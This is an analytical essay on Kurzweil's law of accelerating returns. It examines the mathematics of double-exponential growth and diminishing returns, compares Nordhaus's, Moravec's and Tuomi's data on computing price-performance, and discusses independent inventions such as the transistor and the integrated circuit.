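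Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives an example of this slower kind of acceleration. If a quantity grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow only as exp(0.05t²). *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of 800 years of small arms, likewise treats the "quadratic exponential" and Kurzweil's double exponential as separate models. The two models diverge widely over time. Suppose a growth rate rises from 20% to 40% over fifty years. A century later it will be 80% if it rises linearly, and 160% if it rises exponentially. The 2005 appendix corrects the mistake, so the model does give the double exponential Kurzweil had claimed.

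### What the fitted formula gives

Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century machines. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

In 1900 the inner power equals 1, so the exponent is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5. In 2000 the exponent is 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.4. The term before the subtraction grows by a factor of 3.4 per century. For 2026, 3.4^1.26 is 4.67, so the exponent is 6 × 4.67 − 11 = 17.0.

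The base-10 logarithm of S rises at a rate of 6 × (ln 3.4)/100 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) per year, and S doubles each time its logarithm rises by 0.301. Dividing 0.301 by the yearly rate gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, which shrinks by a factor of 3.4 every century.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 18% | 4.1 |
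| 1950 | about 1 | 37% | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 78% | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 114% | 0.9 |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 | 120% | 0.9 |

The formula accelerates more gently than the data as Kurzweil described them. He put the doubling time in the 1990s at close to one year, but the formula averages 1.3 years for that decade and reaches one year only in 2015. Over ten years, the formula gives about a 220-fold increase, compared with 1,024-fold for doubling every year.

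The measure also changes when the forecast begins. In a note to the 2001 essay, Kurzweil explains that the figures from 2000 onwards assume the kind of calculation used in neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional processor's. He equated this factor with about six years of progress. He was also more cautious in the main text of his book than in its appendix. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expects in the main text that $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The appendix's formula gives that figure for 2026 and nearly 10^19 for 2031.

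A double exponential fits the data for the 49 machines, but a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit a smooth upward curve without identifying its cause. The claim that feedback produced the curve rests on the model's assumptions.

### Did computers produce the knowledge?

In the model, new knowledge about computers comes only from computing power and the money that buys more of it. This cannot be right for the early decades. By the formula, $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours in 1900, and by Kurzweil's own account engineers still designed computers by hand around 1950. Earlier calculators can hardly have caused price-performance to improve by 18% to 37% a year. Engineers also had better machine tools and instruments, as Kurzweil could point out, but the equations leave them out. If the curve was already regular before computers helped to design computers, something else,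 such as demand for calculation, must account for much of the regularity.

The model also assumes that each unit of knowledge adds the same amount of computing power. Kurzweil calls this conservative, because innovations multiply one another's effects. If one invention doubles a computer's speed and another triples it, the two together make it six times as fast. But if each unit of knowledge instead multiplies computing power by a constant C greater than 1, the model fails, because dW/dt is then proportional to C^W and W becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens if dW/dt is proportional to any power of W greater than 1, such as W².

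Ord describes a simple case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI systems do all the work of improving computers, and each doubling of computer speed makes those systems work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Faster computers raise the percentage rate of progress in this case, whereas in Kurzweil's simplest model they only add knowledge in larger absolute amounts, which keeps the percentage rate constant.

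Kurzweil rejects the infinite solutions because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He uses "Singularity" for change so fast that it breaks with previous history, and says that growth rates stay finite. The appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* reaches a double exponential by a second route, adding a network effect. Each member of a network of size n benefits in proportion to ln n, so the whole network's value is proportional to n ln n. Applied to knowledge, this gives dW/dt = W + W ln W. If u = ln W, then du/dt = 1 + u, and starting from W = 1 the solution is W = exp(exp(t) − 1). Kurzweil's printed solution, exp(exp(t)), is too large by a constant factor of e, but the growth is still double exponential.

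Ord considers this form plausible, but only within a narrow range. A slightly stronger effect, such as W(ln W)^1.01, reaches infinity at a finite date, and the acceleration can disappear if new ideas are slightly harder to find.

### Adding diminishing returns

Many economists assume that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Ord's survey of growth models traces one version to the economist Charles Jones in 1995. The simplest way to add this to Kurzweil's model is to raise W to a power r between 0 and 1. With constant resources and a constant k, dW/dt = kW^r. Dividing by W^r and integrating gives

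W = [W₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1−r)).

This is a power of time, not an exponential. If r is 0.5, W eventually grows as t squared, and if r is 0.9, as t to the tenth power. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Even with r = 0.9, where returns diminish only slightly, the fortieth doubling takes 15 times as long as the first.

Growing resources can make up for this. Putting N = c₃ exp(c₄t) back in and absorbing the other constants into k gives

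W^(1−r) = W₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)(kc₃/c₄)(exp(c₄t) − 1).

Over time the exponential term dominates, and W grows as exp(c₄t/(1 − r)). Even mild diminishing returns therefore eventually turn Kurzweil's double exponential into a single exponential, whose rate depends on how fast spending grows. If spending rises by 10% a year and r is 0.5, W eventually grows by 1.1² − 1, or 21% a year, and doubles every 3.6 years. If r is 0.9, it doubles about every nine months.

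| Rule for dW/dt | Long-run growth of W | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| kW^r, with r below 1 | A power of time | Gets longer |
| kW | Exponential | Constant |
| k exp(c₄t) W^r, with r below 1 | Exponential | Settles at a constant |
| ktW | Exponential of t² | Shrinks in proportion to 1/t |
| k exp(c₄t) W | Double exponential | Shrinks exponentially |
| kW² | Infinite at a finite date | Falls to zero at that date |

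A period of acceleration is not enough to tell which rule applies. If returns diminish while budgets grow, growth that starts below its long-run rate speeds up before settling at that rate. While growth is speeding up, the curve bends upwards much as a double exponential does, but the two lead to very different forecasts.

### How fast did resources have to grow?

Comparing the fitted formula with the model gives some evidence for diminishing returns. In Kurzweil's equations, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to the resources devoted to computation. The formula's growth rate rose 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, so resources should also have risen 3.4-fold, or about 1.2% a year. But the appendix puts those resources at about $1 trillion a year in 2005, which at 1.2% growth implies nearly $300 billion a year in 1900, when the most advanced product was a machine for counting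 punched cards. Faster growth in spending would not fit the chart either. If spending had grown 10% a year from 1900, the model's doubling time would have fallen below three hours by 2000.

The numbers are more believable with r below 1. Price-performance rose by 14.4 powers of ten over the century. For its growth rate to also become 3.4 times as high, resources would have to rise about 94-fold if r is 0.9, and about 2,600-fold if r is 0.8. An industry that started from almost nothing could have grown that much. Duplicated effort would also help explain the gap, since doubling the number of researchers working at the same time usually less than doubles progress. Either way, Kurzweil's data fit better with growing budgets making up for increasing difficulty than with the proportional feedback in his equations.

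Critics have also looked for diminishing returns in what people achieve with computers. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that the computing power used for chess grew by an average of 38% a year. Yet a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years. Ord replies that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time, so each 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

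We therefore cannot determine r from the chess record, because r depends on the scale we use. Kurzweil's W has the same problem, since there is no natural unit for knowledge of how to build computers. The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific progress is linear, even though the number of scientists grows exponentially and they build on past results. If W had grown linearly and V were proportional to W, computing power would also have grown linearly, which it plainly has not. So if Chollet is right about this kind of knowledge, each unit of it must multiply computing power and be harder to find than the last.

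Another obstacle, Ord points out, is that feedback takes time. Kurzweil's equations treat it as continuous, but engineers can't use a better chip to design its successor until it has been made and put in a computer. Ord calls the length of this loop the "generation time", and expects some loops, such as replacing today's most advanced lithography machines, to take decades. If the loop cannot get shorter than some minimum and each pass brings the same percentage improvement, growth settles into an ordinary exponential. A double exponential then requires a larger percentage improvement with each pass. With two-year generations, Kurzweil's formula requires price-performance to grow by a factor of 1.4 per generation in 1900, 3.2 in 2000 and 4.9 in 2026.

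### Kurzweil on limits, and the law restated

Kurzweil answers critics who expect the trend to run out by arguing that the sequence of paradigms can continue without limit even though each paradigm has one. He grants that rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially only until they run short of food and space, but argues that technology draws on "relatively unbounded" resources: the tools each stage provides for the next, and the variety that comes from human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy set an ultimate limit to computation, but does not expect civilisation to approach it this century. In 2001 he already had three-dimensional circuits in mind as a sixth paradigm.

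This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that the end of transistor shrinking must end progress in computing. It is weaker against diminishing returns, which can slow progress long before physics stops it. It also largely leaves out spending on computation, which cannot outgrow the economy forever. If spending levelled off, growth even in Kurzweil's model would stop accelerating and continue as an ordinary exponential at the rate it had reached. With r below 1, growth would slow to a power of time.

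In a 2012 book, Kurzweil still described the growth of price-performance as "perfectly smooth" and doubly exponential, and said it had held steady for 110 years. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps the causal claim that each advance makes the next easier to design, and still expects the trend to outlast transistors. But the main chart now covers only programmable computers, from 1939 to 2023, and he describes its shape on a logarithmic scale as a "roughly straight line", which would mean a constant doubling time. He puts that time at about sixteen months, up from one year in 2001. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that his own data for 2023 fall two orders of magnitude short of the 10^16 he had forecast.

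The new figures still show some acceleration. Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing power as in 1959 and 11,200 times as much as in 2005. If the end date is 2023, price-performance doubled about every 20 months between 1959 and 2005 and about every 16 months afterwards. The fitted formula gives doubling times of 18 and 12 months for the same two periods.

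## Is the century-long curve real?

The machines behind Kurzweil's formula had little in common. A census tabulator of 1890 counted punched cards, an adding machine of 1910 summed ledgers, and a personal computer of 2000 ran a word processor. Anyone who plots them together has to choose a common task, and a price, date and speed for each machine. Each choice can move a machine up or down by several doublings.

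### Comparing an adding machine with a computer

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, took a clerk with pencil and paper as the unit. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 has a computing power of 1. Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War only added, so Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, rated them mainly by addition time and treated multiplication as repeated addition. A formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec combines the two operations:

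power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8].

Memory and word length are in bits, and times are in seconds. The numerator approximates how much information one operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. A five-digit number has 16.6 bits, and Nordhaus gives the clerk a memory of 3.3 bits, so the numerator is 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0. The denominator is (49 + 80)/8 = 16.1, so the clerk's power is about 1, as it should be.

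For computers from the 1940s to the 1970s, Nordhaus used an index by Kenneth Knight of RAND, which also counts the time spent getting data in and out. For later ones he used benchmarks, standard sets of programs that testers time. Small errors could build up when measures are chained together like this, so a colleague checked the result by timing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer. That machine equaled 470 billion clerks by Moravec's formula and 410 billion by the chained index. The difference is about 15%, which is small compared with a rise of more than eleven powers of ten.

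That agreement only covers arithmetic. In an 1889 test, Herman Hollerith's tabulator got through 10,491 census cards in five and a half hours, far faster than any other method, but it could not subtract or multiply. Its score therefore depends almost entirely on whether the task is counting cards or doing sums. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, presents the same problem. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) for chess and only 1,000 MIPS for general work, a difference of more than eleven doublings.

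When a person operates the machine, speed also depends on the operator's skill. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator in Japan took 120 seconds with an electric calculator. Japanese licensing exams suggest that an ordinary abacus user was only about 10% faster than someone with a pencil.

The price can be a machine's purchase price, its rental price, or the full cost of running it. Knight's data, which The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) reanalyses, give the seconds of machine time that a dollar would rent. Nordhaus charged each machine 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, spread over 2,000 hours of use, and added operating costs. A million-dollar computer therefore costs $100 an hour before operating costs. Dividing speed by the purchase price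 alone, as in calculations per second per $1,000, works well enough for computers but not for the earliest methods. Pencil arithmetic would beat any adding machine, because a pencil costs almost nothing and the measure leaves out the clerk's wages, which were the main cost of calculating in 1900.

Speed is also ambiguous. The IBM 7090, an early transistor computer, had a clock cycle of 2.18 microseconds, or about 459,000 cycles a second. But most instructions took several cycles, and Slashdot's *A Quadrillion Mainframes on Your Lap* gives its real speed as about 100,000 instructions a second. Early machines also often broke down. According to a reader's comment on The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023), vacuum-tube computers such as ENIAC worked 50 to 60% of the day.

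A fivefold error matters little over the whole period. Nordhaus found that the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion between 1850 and 2006, which is about 43 halvings, and a fivefold error equals only 2.3 halvings. Over a few decades of slow progress, though, an error of that size could create most of the trend or hide it.

### Tuomi's objections to Kurzweil's chart

Organisers of a 2003 Stanford conference billed Kurzweil to debate the law of accelerating returns with Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton, according to Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration*. Tuomi's criticisms that year covered individual machines on the chart and the way Kurzweil measured progress.

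Tuomi objected to the inclusion of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable mechanical computer, which Kurzweil had placed near 1900. A timeline from Trinity College Dublin dates the idea to 1834 and describes the machine as part-built by 1871. Nobody ever sold or timed a complete one, so its price and speed are guesses, and Kurzweil's date is decades off. Tuomi is right that it doesn't belong on the chart. Because it sits at the start of the trend, it also distorts the slope more than a bad point in the middle would. Removing it still leaves 48 other points.

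Tuomi also disputed the price Kurzweil used for the IBM 7090, but this matters less. Even a tenfold error would move its point by only 3.3 doublings, and the point sits near the middle of the chart, where it hardly affects the slope.

The complaint that Kurzweil used theoretical speeds is more serious, because it could apply to every machine. If theoretical speeds were always too high by the same factor, the whole line would shift upwards without changing its slope. The slope is wrong only if the exaggeration changes over time, and the evidence on that is mixed. Tuomi notes that Intel's 8088 needed an average of 12 clock cycles for each instruction, while processors of 2002 could execute three or more instructions per cycle. Clock speed alone would therefore understate the progress between them by a factor of at least 36. But processors also had to wait for memory, because the connections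 to it were about ten times slower than those inside the chip, and newer software used up much of the extra speed.

Nordhaus measured the effect for ordinary personal computers. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose about 490-fold on his index, but only about 180-fold on WorldBench, a series of tests from *PC World* magazine. So the index may have overstated the decade's progress by a factor of 2.7. Even at the lower figure, performance per dollar doubled every 16 months.

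Tuomi had gone further in 2002, arguing that computing power has no well-defined measure, so nobody could show that it had grown exponentially. He was right that it lacks such a measure. When Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 machines over 11 months, one gave an improvement of 27% a year and the other 46%, and the publishers could not explain why. But a disagreement about the rate is not evidence against exponential growth. Tuomi's better evidence is that progress was uneven. Intel's ratings in millions of instructions per second stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982.

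### Falling prices and an arithmetical mistake

Tuomi's remaining objection was that studies of quality-adjusted prices found them falling more slowly than the popular versions of Moore's Law implied. The average desktop computer cost about as much in 1999 as in 1978, so economists had to estimate how much better it had become. Suppose a computer with a 100-megahertz processor costs $500 more than a similar one with a 60-megahertz processor. If the faster model sells a year later for what the slower one used to cost, economists count that as a $500 price cut.

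In his 2003 reply, Kurzweil pointed out that Tuomi had wrongly converted a price fall of 32% a year into a halving time of 30 months. A price that falls by 32% a year is multiplied by 0.68 each year, so it halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.68 = 1.8 years, or just under 22 months. Thirty months is the doubling time for a quantity that grows by 32% a year. But when a price falls by 32%, a dollar buys 1/0.68 = 1.47 times as much, which is growth of 47%.

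Kurzweil is plainly right about this, and the same mistake runs through Tuomi's 2002 paper.

| Quality-adjusted prices of personal computers | Fall per year | Halving time in Tuomi (2002) | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktops, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktops, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| A rival estimate, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

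Tuomi concluded that the evidence contradicted a halving of computing costs every 18 months. With the arithmetic corrected, the desktop figures for the late 1990s show prices falling slightly faster than that. The rest of the table still supports Tuomi. Prices fell much more slowly before 1989, and the halving times in the two estimates for the late 1990s differ almost threefold, so economists did not know the true rate even for a familiar product.

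These prices also measure something different from what Kurzweil measured. In late 2005 a Dell computer cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218. The rest went on the disk drive, case, ports, software and assembly, most of which probably got cheaper more slowly than calculation did. According to US government figures, the real price of computers and related equipment halved about every 3.7 years between 1969 and 2004. Nordhaus finds that the price of computing power halved every 1.4 years over nearly the same period.

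Nordhaus's own example suggests that the parts of a computer that do not compute explain little of this gap, though he attributes much of it to them. If computing fell from all of a machine's cost in 1965 to a quarter of it in 2005, allowing for this raises the yearly rate of decline only from 45% to 48%. He also suggests that government statisticians priced the components and never tested how fast the computers ran, which probably matters more. Performance tests are better evidence of the cost of a calculation, and they support Kurzweil, but Tuomi's prices are a better guide to what buyers got for their money.

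### Two other reconstructions

Moravec's chart covers 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 and shows how many MIPS $1,000 would buy. Like Kurzweil, Moravec describes the growth as faster than exponential. He estimates that calculation became a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940, a doubling every four years, and that the computing available at a given cost rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, a doubling every two years. He puts the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

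Kurzweil and Moravec shared data, so this is not fully independent support for Kurzweil. Moravec's file of machines is a source for two charts in *The Singularity Is Near*: the twentieth-century chart, whose sources are listed in *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, and the extended chart in *Exponential Growth of Computing*. If Moravec rated an early calculator too low, the mistake could appear in both men's curves. The caption in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3* credits a class at New York University with his data for 1987 to 1994.

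Nordhaus also started from Moravec's data, but he went back to original sources because the file was poorly documented and partly inaccurate (Nordhaus 2002, *The Progress of Computing*). The 2002 version covered 187 devices, and the 2007 version covered 253. For the years before 1940, he and Eric Weese of Yale found historical records on 32 technologies, 12 of which had price and performance data that he considered reasonably reliable. He fitted a trend to the logarithm of the cost of computing, letting the slope change every ten years from 1945.

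His percentages are logarithmic growth rates, so dividing ln 2 by the rate gives the doubling time. The table shows the result beside Moravec's figures.

| Period | Doubling time in years, Moravec | Doubling time in years, Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to the early 1940s | 4 | No clear improvement |
| 1945–1955 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 2, then 1.5 | 3.2 |
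| 1985–1995 | 1.5, then about 1 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1 (to 1997) | 1.1 |

The two series agree fairly well after the war but badly before it. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computing fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the true rate could easily have been zero. Even if the cost fell by 2.6% a year, two standard errors above the estimate, price-performance would have less than tripled in forty years. Kurzweil's formula implies that price-performance rose about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940.

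Nordhaus estimated that the change most likely came in 1944, though the data cannot distinguish that year from nearby ones. The 2002 version, with fewer machines and different cut-off years, also found a sharp break around 1940. The later changes are less certain. The first version shows a slowdown from 1960 to 1980, while the second has its slowest decade from 1975 to 1985. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Both versions show faster progress afterwards.

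The pre-war disagreement is too large for rough data alone to explain. Nordhaus warns that estimates of early machines' performance differ by up to a factor of three. He estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were about a tenfold improvement on a skilled clerk. If the estimates at both ends were off by a factor of three, and both errors understated progress, the true gain would be 90-fold, still far below a thousandfold.

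Some of the disagreement comes from what each man counted. Nordhaus included running costs, such as the operator's wages, which a better machine could do little to reduce. From the clerk to the typical machine of 1900–1939, the cost of a calculation fell fivefold relative to other prices and ninefold relative to wages. He also fitted his trend to all the machines he could find, whereas Kurzweil plotted only the leading ones. The end date matters too. The first relay computers in Nordhaus's data date from 1939, so a comparison that runs to 1940 can include them, but one that ends in 1935 cannot. These differences do not explain all of the disagreement, because the estimates also differ on speed, which wages do not affect. Nordhaus has the best pre-war machines at 10 to 100 times the speed of a clerk, while Moravec has them at a thousand times. Nordhaus's figures deserve more trust here because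 he checked the sources.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the shape of the curve on six long data series for storing, transmitting and processing information, most of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject a constant growth rate but not growth with shrinking doubling times. This supports Kurzweil and Moravec against the view that progress was a plain exponential from the start. It supports a double exponential less strongly, because a series that stays nearly flat until 1944 and then grows at a constant rate would also fail a test for one constant rate over the whole period.

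Nordhaus's post-war figures do not look much like a double exponential either. A double exponential's growth rate should rise steadily, but the rate in his figures falls from 45% a year in 1945–1955 to 22% in 1975–1985, jumps to 74%, and then slips to 61%. Progress did accelerate, but in two steps with a slowdown between them. The doubling time averaged about 1.9 years from 1945 to 1985 and about one year from 1985 to 2006.

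### Why the handovers look smooth

Kurzweil's argument for a law depends heavily on smooth transitions between paradigms, but part of that smoothness comes from how machines are selected for the chart.

Suppose an old kind of machine has stalled at a price-performance of 100. Engineers build a new kind that starts at 1 and doubles every year. For the first 6.6 years the new kind is worse value, so few people buy it and a chart of the best machines leaves it out. The line cannot drop when the chart switches to the new kind, because the switch happens only once the new kind is at least as good as the old one. The same would happen with any two technologies whose progress is continuous, whether or not a law connects them.

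Selection does not guarantee a constant slope. In this example the line is flat for 6.6 years and then climbs steeply. So the useful evidence is whether growth kept its pace each time one technology replaced another, and Nordhaus's data are mixed on this. The slope changed enormously when electronic computers replaced calculators. It changed little in the late 1950s, when transistors replaced tubes. Progress slowed in the 1970s, when the microprocessor arrived.

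The first of these handovers also shows how price-performance can hide a jump in speed. The typical machine of the 1940s was about 94 times as fast as the typical machine of 1900–1939, but early electronic computers were so expensive that the cost of a calculation fell only by a factor of 3.6. On a chart of price-performance, the new machines therefore start close to where the old ones stopped. Buyers contribute to this continuity, since few will pay for a faster machine that is much worse value.

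The chart leaves out technologies that never became competitive, so it makes replacements seem to arrive more reliably than they do. In 1998 Moravec listed several possible successors to the ordinary transistor, including single-electron transistors, single-molecule switches, and quantum computers. He described such contenders as waiting on laboratory benches in case the leading technology failed. Any that never become competitive will also be missing from the chart.

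Choosing which machines to plot can affect the curve most in the early decades. Nordhaus found that price-performance varied widely between devices a century ago but very little by the 1990s, and Moravec thought competition had eliminated the weaker machines. When price-performance varies widely, a line through the best machines can differ greatly from a line through typical ones. The best machines of 1900 were also rare. Manufacturers had made only about 8,200 calculating devices in total by then, compared with 910,000 by 1920, so most people still did sums by hand at the start of Kurzweil's chart.

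The total gain is still enormous. Even if Nordhaus were wrong by a factor of ten at each end, a calculation would have become about 70 billion times cheaper since 1850. Kurzweil is also right that rapid progress began before the chip. In the decade after 1945, when computers ran on vacuum tubes, the cost of computing halved about every 18 months. But Nordhaus's evidence shows fast growth only for electronic machines, which are the last three of Kurzweil's five paradigms. Nearly all of these machines also share one basic design, the stored-program computer of the mid-1940s, so they are a narrower test of a general law than a century of unrelated machines would be.

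## Shared incentives among inventors and rival firms

If shared incentives explain the regular progress of computing, engineers who knew nothing of one another should have invented similar devices. The transistor, the integrated circuit and the programmable computer each had at least two independent inventors. The strength of this evidence depends on what the inventors already had in common.

### Two transistors, six months apart

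John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor in December 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. They pressed two closely spaced gold contacts against a slab of germanium and found that a signal at one contact could control a larger current through the other. Bell Labs kept the device secret until 30 June 1948. By then Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working near Paris, had an almost identical one. Riordan (2005), in *How Europe Missed The Transistor*, dates their first consistent results to June 1948 and concludes that they could not have copied Bell's device because it was still secret.

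The evidence for the Paris date is weaker than for the American one. Riordan relies partly on Mataré's memory and calls the historical record "still-sketchy". Mataré and Welker's employer applied for a French patent only in August, six weeks after the Bell announcement, and Bardeen and Brattain's explanation probably influenced the application's account of the physics. But while working on German radar, Mataré had noticed that when two metal points touched germanium less than a tenth of a millimetre apart, the voltage on one sometimes changed the current through the other. By then he had been following this effect for years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1948*, he got amplification only occasionally until Welker supplied purer germanium.

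The two groups had a lot in common. Radar receivers needed silicon or germanium crystals because the vacuum tubes of the time could not handle radar's high frequencies, so laboratories on both sides of the war learned to purify these materials. Physicists in Germany and England had already worked out much of what happens where a metal point touches a semiconductor. In March 1945 Welker tested another kind of amplifier, which used an electric field to control the current. A Bell Labs group that included Brattain and William Shockley tried much the same thing that spring, and both tests failed. After the war both groups worked for telephone systems, which needed amplifiers for long lines.

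This shared background explains why the two devices matched even in detail. Kelly argues in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that the general idea of an invention is inevitable but its form is not, and he lists the transistor's materials among the accidental details. Yet the two groups used the same materials. That makes the coincidence more striking, but it also makes the groups less like separate trials, because each consisted of physicists trained on wartime radar who were building for a telephone company in 1948.

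France and the United States converged on the transistor, but at first only the United States kept paying to improve it. The French government put its money into nuclear research, support for the Paris laboratory faded, and both men went back to Germany in the early 1950s. In 1953, Mataré's new company, Intermetall, showed a transistor radio, more than a year before Texas Instruments claimed the first one. An American firm bought Intermetall that same year and shifted it from research to production. Engineers everywhere soon replaced the point-contact transistor with the sturdier junction transistor. *The Transistor, Part 3* (2018) argues that the later gains in speed and cost would never have come if invention had stopped with Bardeen and Brattain.

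### Integrated circuits and early computers

Kilby and Noyce are a better example of different approaches to the same goal, because their circuits differed more. Kilby demonstrated a working circuit at Texas Instruments in September 1958. Noyce wrote down his version at Fairchild in January 1959, two months before Texas Instruments announced Kilby's. Noyce's design relied on his colleague Jean Hoerni's method for making flat transistors, and Kilby had nothing comparable. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* credits Hoerni's method with turning chipmaking from a handicraft into volume production.

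The two inventors had learned the same technology and were trying to please the same customer, though neither copied the other's circuit. Texas Instruments had licensed the transistor from Bell Labs, and Noyce had worked for Shockley after Shockley left Bell. Both firms also knew that the armed forces wanted smaller and more reliable electronics.

Some inventors of early computers worked independently, while others borrowed ideas. Konrad Zuse had a programmable binary machine running on punched-tape instructions in Germany in 1941, and Kelly notes that it went unnoticed in Britain and the United States for decades. George Stibitz at Bell Labs had begun building binary calculators in 1937. Both men used relays, which telephone exchanges had made cheap and reliable. By contrast, John Mauchly, one of the designers of ENIAC, had visited John Atanasoff in Iowa in 1941 to see his electronic calculator.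 An American judge struck down the ENIAC patent in 1973, partly for that reason.

Computer designers mostly stopped working independently in 1945, when John von Neumann's report on the stored-program computer began to circulate and became the starting point for designers in several countries. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing began to fall rapidly at almost exactly this time. The rapid progress therefore came while designers were reading one another's work, after years of isolation with little clear progress.

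### What multiple discoveries prove

Kelly's examples extend beyond computing. The most carefully controlled one is from the Second World War, when secrecy kept teams of nuclear scientists apart. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, had independently derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. They used different notation and assumptions, and four teams largely ignored the result as theoretical. Here too the teams shared a starting point, because physicists had published the discovery of fission before the war.

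Surveys suggest that such coincidences are common. In a 1974 survey, 62% of 1,718 American academic scientists believed that someone else had anticipated their work at least once. Among 203 British high-energy physicists, the figure was 64%. The economist Adam Jaffe looked at patent disputes over who came first, and in 45% of them both sides could show a working model within six months of each other. That last figure is weak evidence about inventions in general, because a dispute arises only when two people claim the same invention.

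Kelly also draws on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who sorted 1,546 cases of parallel discovery by how many people had made each one. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly takes this to mean that the discoveries were bound to happen and that luck decided only who made them. The distribution does not show that. If an average of μ people find each available discovery, then

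share found by exactly k people = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!,

and the share that nobody finds is e^(−μ). The ratio of discoveries with two finders to those with three is 3/μ. If pairs are three times as common as triples, μ is 1, and 37% of the available discoveries go unfound in the period. For 95% of them to turn up, μ has to be about 3, and triples would then be as common as pairs. So a Poisson curve supports inevitability only if μ is high.

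Kelly replies, fairly, that the lists miss most multiples. They leave out discoveries that a second person was about to make. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for example, wrote that he dropped a set of questions after seeing that others had begun to pursue them. The true μ is therefore higher than the recorded one, by an unknown amount.

### Kelly's argument from the curves

Multiple discoveries concern what people invent, so Kelly needs something more to explain steady rates of progress. He argues that the direction of progress is inevitable but its rate depends on economics. His 2009 essay *Progression of the Inevitable* offers three kinds of evidence: trends that hold steady despite attempts to shift them, ancient technologies that appeared in a similar order on different continents, and multiple discoveries. He concedes that proof would require running history again.

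Of these examples, inventions on different continents are the most independent, because the people there had little or no contact with each other. But they show only that some inventions tend to come before others, over thousands of years. For evidence about rates of progress, Kelly has to rely on modern curves, such as those for disk storage and DNA sequencing, which began before anyone noticed them.

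Laboratories and disk drives are full of chips, so these curves might all be results of Moore's Law. Kelly asked the people who had plotted the curves about this. Carlson replied that the falling cost of DNA sequencing came mostly from new methods, cheaper reagents and doing many reactions at once, and that an end to Moore's Law would not have much effect. Kryder saw no direct link between chips and magnetic disks, because the physics and the factories differ. But Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied the growth of the internet, thought the trends were highly correlated because they drew on the same science, which would make them weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated cases.

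Kelly also relies on the early part of Kurzweil's chart, which predates any industry plan. This would be his best evidence if it were accurate, but given Nordhaus's pre-war figures, there may have been no curve before the 1940s.

Incentives also failed to produce such a curve in cases other than the fuel economy of cars. Kelly also lists the top speed of electric motors, the hardness of steel and the yield of sulphuric acid. An even better example comes from chipmaking itself, in the diameter of silicon wafers. In 1975 Moore extrapolated it, partly to show how silly such exercises could be, and got a wafer nearly two metres across by 2000. Actual wafers reached 300 millimetres. The firms that kept shrinking components could not keep enlarging wafers at the old rate, even though they had the same customers and the same fear of rivals.

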